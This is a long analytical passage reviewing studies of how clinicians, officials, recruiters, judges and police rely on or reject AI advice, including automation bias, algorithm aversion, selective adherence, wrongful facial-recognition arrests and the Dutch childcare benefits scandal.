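Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested how clinicians respond to an AI that relies on an irrelevant feature. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states took part. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without AI, then saw AI predictions for six more, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) gives the example of a model biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people.

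Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, according to Physician's Weekly (2023). The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. Among the roughly half of clinicians who also saw an explanation of what the model had used, the standard model raised accuracy by 4.4 points and the biased model lowered it by 9.1. The explanations pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they did not help clinicians recover from the decline.

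The average may understate how much the biased model misled clinicians where it was wrong, because accuracy was measured across judgements about all three conditions. If the model had misled clinicians about only one condition per patient, an 11.3-point fall overall would mean a fall of about 34 points on that condition.

As with the aid in Skitka's simulator, how much the AI helps depends on how often it fails. AI recommendations without explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points on ordinary cases and lowered it by 11.3 on misleading ones. If those effects stayed the same, using the AI would improve accuracy as long as fewer than 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%, of cases were misleading, compared with 50% in the experiment.

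### Pathologists and tumour cells

In many medical tasks the answer is a number, so a person can move their answer part of the way towards the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did the task alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

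The researchers used outputs from a real AI model instead of inventing them. About half of the outputs on the 20 images were highly accurate. The others contained substantial errors, partly because some images came from datasets unlike the model's training data.

The experts' estimates improved with the AI. Their average distance from the correct percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with time pressure. Everyone saw the same images again in the second round, so practice may have contributed, although the two-week gap should have limited this.

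To count negative consultations, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 aided judgements, experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. The researchers report 38/560, or about 7%, as the rate of automation bias, within the 6 to 11% range found in earlier medical studies.

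This 7% is a share of all aided judgements, so the rate must be higher among those where the expert was initially right and the AI's advice was wrong. For example, if the AI was on the wrong side for four of the 20 images, the experts received wrong advice in 112 judgements. If they had initially been right in 90 of these, the 38 negative consultations would be 42% of those 90. Similarly, 67 switches in 560 judgements do not establish that the experts were reluctant to change their minds, as Rosbach and colleagues suggest they were, because the AI must have already agreed with them in many of the other judgements.

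Some of the 38 may also have nothing to do with the AI. Suppose the true figure is 30%, the AI estimates 20%, and an expert's estimates average 28% with a standard deviation of five points. The expert's first estimate will be above 25% and the second below it about 20% of the time, even if the expert ignores the AI. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

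### How far people move towards the AI

Researchers often measure partial influence with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

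Rosbach and colleagues also used a version of the weight that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the person's change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. They acknowledge that this version ignores the direction of the change. If an expert first says 30%, sees the AI's 40% and then says 20%, the ordinary weight is −1, but the adjusted one is 10/(10 + 20) = 0.33. Random changes therefore look like reliance on the AI, so the experts' average of 0.51 is probably too high.

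The researchers also fitted a statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The coefficients were 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. This method keeps the direction of each change, but it may overstate the AI's influence, because a second look at the same image may by itself bring an expert closer to the truth, and therefore closer to a reasonably accurate AI. The experts also moved towards the AI when its advice was poor, though less strongly, which suggests that the second look does not explain all of the movement.

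Rosbach and colleagues call this shift anchoring, but a weight near one half is not necessarily a mistake. If two estimates have independent errors and neither is consistently too high or too low, the best weight for the AI's estimate is

*w* = *s*ₚ² / (*s*ₚ² + *s*ₐ²)

where *s*ₚ and *s*ₐ are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the person's and the AI's errors. If both are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the AI's errors are half as large as the person's, it is 0.8, and if they are twice as large, it is 0.2. Rosbach and colleagues themselves cite the view that a weight of 0.5 is generally rational. Their better evidence of a problem is that experts could not fully disregard the poor estimates.

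Time pressure increased reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 on the adjusted measure, but it did not increase the number of negative consultations, which was 19 in each condition. The errors in those cases averaged 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. The researchers interpret the larger errors as more severe automation bias. However, there were few cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference has a standard error of roughly six points and could easily be due to chance.

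Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step experience scale, so it was 0.18 lower among people with more than 15 years of experience than among those with less than five. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. Those who were more confident in the aided round relied on it more, but their confidence may have come from moving towards the AI's answer.

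### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can give a doctor a diagnosis with fluent reasons for it, which might make a mistake harder to spot. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for a randomised trial of automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT-4o. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions. One group received the suggestions unchanged, while the other received suggestions with serious, deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Sánchez reports that the doctors who received errors reasoned less accurately.

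The trial is useful because consulting the model was voluntary and the participants knew about its weaknesses. However, both groups had the model, so the comparison again combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course made doctors less vulnerable to wrong advice.

Another experiment in Sánchez's review gave doctors the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests that part of what researchers call automation bias in medicine is a general tendency to take advice when uncertain. In the cooperation game that Klingbeil and co-workers studied, by contrast, advice changed players' behaviour only when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The difference may arise because doctors are used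 to consulting colleagues with relevant expertise, while the players had no obvious reason to think a human expert could predict their partner better than they could.

### People who reject good advice

Some people show algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake to automation bias. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, discusses both.

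In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the best-known experiments on how people react to a statistical model's mistakes. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to rely on the model or a human forecaster. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They seemed to judge the model's mistakes more harshly than a person's.

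People do not generally distrust algorithms before seeing them fail. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Rosbach and colleagues put the average weight of algorithmic advice in that research at about 0.45, compared with about 0.3 in ordinary studies of advice. But in one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, people who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

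These findings are compatible with automation bias. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study first saw ten correct suggestions, while the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study saw the model make mistakes. People may therefore trust a system too much until they notice an error and too little afterwards. The same person can also trust a system too much on some cases and too little on others.

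A randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, may be an example of doctors failing to benefit from good advice. Fifty doctors worked on complex written cases, either with their usual reference sources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers used it alone. The uncertainty range for the difference between the two groups of doctors ran from a loss of 4 points with GPT-4 to a gain of 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

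The doctors may have rejected good advice, dismissing GPT-4's correct answers because these contradicted their first impressions. They may instead have asked it poor questions and so never seen the answers that scored 92%. The trial did not test which explanation was right.

### Experts doing their own kind of work

Ziadeh and Knoche investigated why some studies of AI explanations find automation bias and others do not. Most of the studies that found it recruited crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used experts but gave them tasks outside their ordinary work, such as labelling the topics of medical articles.

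When experts did a task that matched their own work, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent. All four studies that found no such bias were of this kind. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had little incentive to check the AI, so they put in as little effort as they could. (The list of studies that found automation bias includes one of them twice, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the counts.)

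Their explanation is plausible, but the studies differed in other ways too. Several of those that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is usually harder than judging something present in the data. The survey also covers only a few studies with experts, and small studies can easily miss an effect. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, wrong suggestions affected even the most experienced radiologists rating mammograms, so professional motivation may reduce automation bias but evidently does not always prevent it.

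Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people rely on an AI most in cases of medium severity, where the evidence is uncertain or conflicting. An expert can ignore a wrong recommendation when the answer is obvious. Researchers who choose mostly difficult cases will find more reliance than those who choose ordinary ones, even with the same experts and AI.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

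The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (uncertainty range 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone. For instance, if a person scores 70% alone and an AI scores 80% alone, a score of 77% for the pair would fit this pattern.

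On decision tasks, a person working with an AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. Results were significantly better on tasks that involved creating content. The combination tended to outperform the person alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

It may seem natural to blame automation bias for the losses, but blind acceptance cannot explain a score below the AI's own. Someone who accepts every answer gets exactly the AI's score. For a simple choice between answers,

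pair's correct answers = AI's correct answers − right answers the person changes + wrong answers the person corrects

People deciding with an AI recommendation are less accurate than the AI alone only if they reject correct recommendations more often than they fix wrong ones. Automation bias can contribute by reducing how many errors they fix, but they must also reject some correct recommendations.

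Radiologists made both mistakes in Dratsch and colleagues' study. The purported AI was right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. On average, the inexperienced radiologists rejected about 5.7 of those 28 correct answers and corrected only 2.4 of the 12 wrong ones. They ended up with 24.7 correct answers, fewer than the 28 they would have got by copying the AI every time. The very experienced radiologists rejected about 5.0 correct answers but corrected 5.5 wrong ones, which gave them 28.5. They did better mainly because they corrected more than twice as many errors, as they rejected correct advice almost as often as the inexperienced radiologists did.

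Vaccaro and colleagues set a demanding standard by comparing each human-AI pair with whichever of the two was better alone, which a hospital may not know in advance. Many of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn a system's strengths, and all of them appeared before the second half of 2023, so they provide little evidence about the latest language models. Still, the meta-analysis is good evidence that adding a person to an accurate AI does not automatically make its decisions more accurate.

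### From the laboratory to the clinic

AI errors are usually far more common in laboratory studies than researchers expect them to be in practice. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the main mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. In the study of faulty language-model advice, the doctors who received such advice saw it in half of their cases. Researchers need frequent errors to measure their effect without asking doctors to read thousands of cases, but this makes an AI look more harmful overall. By Jabbour and colleagues' figures, an AI would lower average accuracy by 4.2 points if its predictions were misleading in half of the cases, but raise it by about 2.2 points if they were misleading in only 5%.

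This calculation assumes that each error does the same damage however rare errors are. But people may become suspicious and check more carefully when they see many errors, and stop checking when they see almost none. A laboratory study could therefore overestimate the total harm and still underestimate the chance that a single error gets through.

AI systems can fail often even in real use. Sánchez describes an independent test of a sepsis warning model that hundreds of American hospitals had already adopted. The model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A clinician who sees one alert at a time is unlikely to notice how often the model fails.

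The mix of patients can be unrealistic too. In Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand's *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), half of the mammograms came from women with cancer, compared with well below 1% in ordinary screening. A radiologist who expects many cancers may look harder and call more images suspicious, with or without an AI.

Participants in laboratory experiments may be careless because no patient will suffer from their mistakes, but they may also be more careful than on a normal shift because they know researchers are watching. They also face no legal consequences. Sánchez points out that a doctor who rejects a correct recommendation could be held liable for ignoring available information, while one who follows a wrong recommendation could be liable for the misdiagnosis. Doctors who fear having to defend a rejection might defer to the AI more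 often than they do in experiments.

Some experiments are more realistic. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, intensive-care doctors examined a patient mannequin, reviewed its medical data and prescribed treatment for sepsis, while an experimenter played the nurse. The doctors received both safe and unsafe AI recommendations. The simulation recreated much of the setting, but the session was too short to reveal slower effects such as a loss of skill.

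The strongest evidence from ordinary care is more favourable to AI than the laboratory results. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), so there was no sign that it had led radiologists to miss more cancers overall.

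However, the trial measured the whole screening arrangement and did not record how the radiologists responded to each wrong suggestion, so it does not show that they resisted the AI's mistakes. An AI could improve the overall result and still lead radiologists to miss a few cancers that they would have found alone.

Researchers cannot deliberately give dangerous advice about real patients to find out how often this happens. A hospital could instead ask doctors to record a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, then use later test results to identify cases where they changed their judgement for the worse. Sánchez proposes studying how often clinicians disagree with or override AI as a possible indicator of safety. Like a rate of agreement, that rate would not show who was right unless someone also checked.

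## Selective use of AI advice in policing, hiring and public services

Officials may hold beliefs about a person's group before they receive AI advice about that person. Suppose a fraud model sends a benefits officer two high-risk warnings, one about an immigrant and one about a parent from the officer's own town. The officer thinks immigrants often cheat, which is group attribution bias. Confirmation bias makes the first warning seem plausible and the second seem like an error, so the officer looks for an innocent explanation only in the second file. Automation bias then leads the officer to treat the first warning as if someone had already checked the facts.

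Selective adherence is the tendency to follow algorithmic advice more readily when it matches a stereotype or prior belief. Under uniform deference, officials would follow advice equally readily whether or not it matched their beliefs. They would pass on any bias in the model, perhaps from skewed labels about groups, but a fair model would make their decisions fairer. Under selective adherence, an official's own prejudice can persist or grow even if the model is fair.

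### How to tell the two patterns apart

Suppose officers who see no advice investigate 40% of immigrants' files and 30% of otherwise identical files from locals. Other officers see the same files with advice either to investigate or not to. Under uniform deference, the advice closes half the gap between the rate without advice and full agreement with the advice. Under selective adherence, it closes 70% of the gap when it fits the stereotype of dishonest immigrants and honest locals, and 30% when it does not. The table shows how many files the officers with advice would investigate.

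| Advice | File | No advice | Uniform deference | Selective adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Immigrant | 40% | 70% | 82% |
| Investigate | Other person | 30% | 65% | 51% |
| Do not investigate | Immigrant | 40% | 20% | 28% |
| Do not investigate | Other person | 30% | 15% | 9% |

Uniform deference halves the original 10-point gap between the groups. Selective adherence widens the gap to 31 points when the advice is to investigate and to 19 points when it is not.

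However, an unequal outcome does not prove selective adherence. If a biased model recommends investigating 60% of immigrants and 20% of other people, officers who defer uniformly will investigate 50% of immigrants and 25% of the rest. Rates of agreement can also mislead, as they did in the medical experiments. In the uniform column, officers follow advice to investigate 70% of the time for immigrants and 65% for others. The advice moved them equally far in both cases, but they were already more likely to investigate immigrants.

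A convincing test therefore needs matched files, randomly assigned advice in both directions, and a group that decides without advice, but few studies have all three.

### Officials and advice that fits a belief

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran the best-known test of selective adherence, in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants who thought the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who thought it came from a human expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias.

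The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result on automation bias and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between human and algorithmic advice. Advice from an algorithm may therefore give officials a respectable reason to act on a stereotype, as advice from a human expert apparently can.

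The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have hidden their prejudices better, or the effect in the second experiment may have been partly due to chance. Two of the experiments tested selective adherence, and only the one without professionals found evidence of it.

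The finding about automation bias is also narrow, because comparing an algorithm with a human expert tests only whether people give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm. People may still follow both sources too readily when other evidence contradicts the advice.

Police officers also seem to prefer advice that fits their expectations. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive-policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement, and explanations of the recommendations did not affect their trust. The researchers note that officers may therefore reject faulty advice, but may also reject corrections from a fair system.

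An officer's professional judgement may reflect years of experience with similar cases rather than a stereotype, in which case it would be reasonable to question advice that contradicts it. Officers who already favour an option will also choose it more often than other officers, whether or not an AI recommends it.

### Professionals who chose job and loan applicants

Most companies that screen applicants with AI also have a person review the results. Kaya and Bogers (2026) point out that there are still few studies comparing the fairness of decisions by people, by AI and by both together. One of the largest, from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In this study, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals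 in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of real people.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants, who did as many addition problems as they could in five minutes and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to return. The researchers then trained AI models to predict these results. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the professionals decided without AI, a third saw the fair model's grades, and a third saw the generic model's.

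Professionals who worked alone favoured women and Germans. Those who saw the fair model's grades favoured Germans but not women. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Professionals who saw its grades discriminated against women and Italians, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead to discrimination. They gave its grades as much weight as other professionals gave the fair model's.

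The professionals often did not follow the AI. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the rival's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion. But the AI may have had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers trained it on these applicants' results and did not test it on new people.

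Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences, but their data do not show that the professionals gave its advice more weight in those cases. People who already prefer men will agree more often with advice to choose a man, even if the advice influences everyone equally. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices by the same amount whether they had the fair model, the generic model or no AI. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a person's bias and a model's bias both affect the decision, but not that either strengthens the other.

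Their conclusion about oversight is still sound, because reviewers cannot be relied on to remove a model's discrimination when they add preferences of their own. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. In interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Some also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

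### Résumés with racially biased recommendations

People followed biased advice much more closely in a University of Washington experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues enlisted 528 Americans online to act as recruiters. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three people to interview. All the candidates were men. Two were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified, to test whether participants were paying attention. The researchers used names and student organisations to indicate race, and had checked that the four qualified candidates' work histories were similar in quality.

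Participants made one choice without AI and three with simulated recommendations. Some recommendations were neutral, some had a bias like that of real language models, and some named every candidate of one race and none of the other. The table gives results for the last kind. The final column shows how far participants moved from the unaided rate towards complete agreement with the AI, as a share of the total distance.

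| Job | AI recommended | Mostly white choices, no AI | Mostly white choices, with AI | Share of the way to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High status | White candidates | 49.3% | 90.4% | 81% |
| High status | Non-white candidates | 49.3% | 9.3% | 81% |
| Low status | White candidates | 41.4% | 84.8% | 74% |
| Low status | Non-white candidates | 41.4% | 13.8% | 67% |

The first and last rows fit the American stereotype that associates white people with high-status jobs, and the other two contradict it. Selective adherence would have produced larger shifts in the rows that fit. The shifts for high-status jobs were equal, and for low-status jobs the advice against the stereotype had slightly more effect, which is close to uniform deference. With the more realistic level of bias, participants' choices were hard to distinguish from the AI's. For example, they chose mostly white candidates for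 high-status jobs 75.0% of the time when the AI favoured white candidates 73.7% of the time.

Participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so every valid choice included at least one person from each group. The 90% figure that Wilson and colleagues highlight is therefore not the share of interviews that went to white candidates. At 90.4%, each white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each non-white candidate about 55%. Without AI, both chances were close to 75%. The disadvantage is still serious, but smaller than readers might infer from the 90% figure.

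The experiment also made it easy to follow the AI. When four candidates are about equally good, people can follow a recommendation with no apparent downside, and participants were paid the same however well they chose. They also saw too few recommendations to recognise a racial pattern easily. Few of these decisions would count as automation bias in the strict sense, because participants had no accessible evidence that the recommended candidates were worse. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study had money at stake, had stated their own preferences beforehand and chose between applicants who differed, which may explain why the AI influenced them less.

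One exploratory analysis suggests that people may resist familiar bias better than unfamiliar bias. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them changed their choices by only 4% on average when extreme advice fitted the stereotype, but by 49.3% when it contradicted the stereotype. This is the opposite of what selective adherence would predict. Wilson and colleagues also cite a German hiring experiment in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed bias in them.

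### Risk scores and the defendant's race

American courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will commit a crime or fail to appear if released before trial. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how such a score affects people's judgement. They trained a model on records of 47,141 released defendants, using age, type of offence, previous arrests and convictions, and missed court dates. The model did not use race, and it was about as accurate as scores in use.

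They then asked 554 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate the risk posed by 25 defendants each. Everyone saw the defendant's race and gender, and a random half of the design also showed the model's score. Both groups judged defendants from the same set of 500, so Green and Chen could measure the score's influence on each defendant's estimate:

influence = (average with score − average without score) / (score − average without score)

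This works like the weight of advice, except that it compares different people instead of the same person before and after.

When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk above the score when the defendant was Black. Both percentages are relative differences. For example, suppose people would estimate a defendant's risk at 30% without help and the score is 50%. If they move 40% of the way towards the score for a white defendant, their estimate rises to 38%. For a Black defendant, the 25.9% stronger influence would raise it to about 40%.

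A two-point difference would matter only in borderline cases, but courts handle large numbers of those. The pattern also fits selective adherence better than most of the other evidence does, because participants accepted warnings about Black defendants more readily and added more to the predicted risk themselves. However, the participants were not judges, and Green and Chen randomised who saw the score but not the defendants' race. The defendants were real people with different records, so some of the gap could come from other differences between Black and white defendants.

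Participants were poor at telling when to use the score. Even when they could see it, their predictions were less accurate than those of the score alone. More confident participants tended to do worse. Participants' opinions of the score's accuracy and fairness were unrelated to how accurate and fair it actually was.

### Judges who can overrule a score

In field studies, judges defer less to algorithmic advice than laboratory experiments suggest. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment before deciding on pretrial release. According to a study that Green and Chen describe, the assessment recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. The share of defendants actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level.

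That study, by Megan Stevenson, found no effect on racial disparities. Alex Albright (2019) studied first bail decisions under the same law and found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar, moderate scores. The two studies measured different things and do not directly contradict each other, but together they leave the effect on racial disparities uncertain. The direction of the overrides in Albright's study resembles selective adherence. Judges may also have seen details that the score left out, such as the circumstances of the alleged offence, and these could differ between the groups.

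Officials can also override a risk score to pursue a goal it doesn't measure. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that many policy decisions must balance reducing risk against other aims, so more accurate predictions may not lead to better decisions. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found an example in Virginia, where judges who used a risk score in felony sentencing were systematically lenient towards young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. This leniency made the score less effective at preventing crime, and would count as a mistake in a study that measured only reoffending, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence.

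### Wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition match

In facial-recognition cases, there is often contrary evidence that police could check. Police submit an image of an unknown person, usually from a security camera, and software ranks photographs in a database by their similarity to it. An examiner picks a candidate from the list. Detectives may then put that person's photograph in a line-up and ask a witness whether any of the faces is the culprit's.

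Robert Williams's case shows how each step can appear to confirm the last. In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A search based on the security footage ranked an old driver's licence photograph of Williams ninth among the possible matches, according to records from his later lawsuit, and the examiner chose him. The resulting report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. Detectives showed a line-up of six photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the footage.

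Police arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. They had not checked whether he had an alibi. He later found a video he had posted while driving home from work at about the time of the theft. In 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up.

The line-up gave the police much less new evidence than it seemed to. Suppose detectives think there is a 50% chance that the match is right. Suppose also that a witness would pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time, and an innocent suspect who doesn't especially resemble the culprit 6% of the time. An identification would raise the probability of guilt to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.06), or 91%. But facial-recognition software selects people because they look like the culprit. If a witness would pick such an innocent person 30% of the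 time, the same identification raises the probability to only 67%. If the witness has seen only the footage the software used, as in Williams's case, even 67% may be too high.

*The Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after a facial-recognition match. Police could probably have ruled out most of them before the arrest with basic checks, such as verifying alibis or comparing tattoos. The *Post* also examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people identified by the software without independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

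Other cases have come to light since. *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 that New York police had arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. The victim had picked him from a line-up, and his phone's location data put him miles away at the time of the crime. In 2026 news organisations reported that Angela Lipps, a woman from Tennessee, had spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, although bank records placed her in Tennessee. The number of known cases is a minimum, because police often do not tell defendants that they used the software. Nobody knows how many searches led to correct arrests or how often detectives rejected a wrong match, so the cases cannot give an error rate.

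It is also unclear how much of this is automation bias. Detroit's police chief estimated in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if his officers used nothing else, so the department knew it was unreliable on its own. The detectives in Robert Williams's case looked for further evidence that could support the match but did not check evidence that could refute it, which is closer to confirmation bias. The line-up also let them record the software's suggestion as a human identification, much as the moderator in the discussion-site example turned the model's guess into a confirmed label.

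Nearly all of the eight people in the *Post*'s count were Black. Selective adherence is one possible reason, since detectives may have questioned matches less when the suspect fitted their expectations. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2019 that many algorithms produce more false matches for Black faces. Black people are also overrepresented in police photograph databases, and witnesses are generally worse at recognising faces of another race. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need records of the matches that detectives rejected, broken down by the suspect's race.

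### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which preceded Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's third experiment, had several causes, and accounts of it often overstate the algorithm's role. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score benefit applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed a high-scoring application received no explanation of its score.

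Officials used the model to choose whom to check, but not to decide the penalty. They also opened investigations without it. In some of these, they suspected whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them. They classed many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which denied them an affordable repayment plan. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, a parent who had made a small mistake, such as failing to prove they had paid their full share of the costs, could have to return a whole year's benefits. The courts accepted this reading until 2019.

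Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the Dutch government resigned in January 2021. A fair model would have spread the checks more evenly, but the families it selected would still have faced ruinous demands over small errors. Both the model and officials clearly discriminated. Establishing selective adherence as well would require data on how often officials dismissed high scores for Dutch and non-Dutch parents.

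### When human discretion corrects the model

Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some of the best evidence that people can improve on a model's recommendations. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect, and an algorithm gives each report a risk score. An analysis of four years of decisions estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. Workers reduced the gap to 9%. In interviews, they said they considered a family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations.

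A smaller gap does not by itself prove that the workers made better decisions. They corrected an error if the algorithm overestimated the risk to Black children, but otherwise they may have left some children in danger. The figure for the algorithm alone is also an estimate, because the county never let it decide by itself.

A technical fault provided a better test of whether workers could recognise bad advice. For a time, the system displayed some miscalculated scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) compared these with the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers did not know about the fault, so they must have relied on other information about the family.

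These workers could read what the caller had reported, which the model could not. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had four similar résumés and nothing to suggest that a recommendation was wrong. This extra evidence may explain much of the difference in results, though the workers also had training, experience and more responsibility for the outcome.

People can have relevant information that an algorithm lacks and still use it poorly. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% made more accurate and fairer decisions than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm did not have, and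 to react less to dramatic recent events.

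## How human review weakens with time and workload

A moderator who reads every flagged post carefully in a tool's first week may approve most of them at a glance a year later. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this decline in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and aircraft where a computer controlled the process and a person watched for faults. Engineers had installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, but they then asked the operator to check its work.

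The operator also kept whatever the designers could not automate, such as taking over in an emergency. Skills fade without practice, so someone who has only watched a process for years may handle it like a beginner when it needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, which later operators would never learn. On the discussion site, the first moderators judged thousands of posts before the tool existed, while a new recruit may never have judged one without seeing the tool's output. Strauch (2017), in a paper also called *Ironies of Automation*, concluded that the problems Bainbridge raised were still unresolved.

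### A thousand decisions

Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong. The company replaces it with one that gets only ten wrong, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches a smaller share of the errors.

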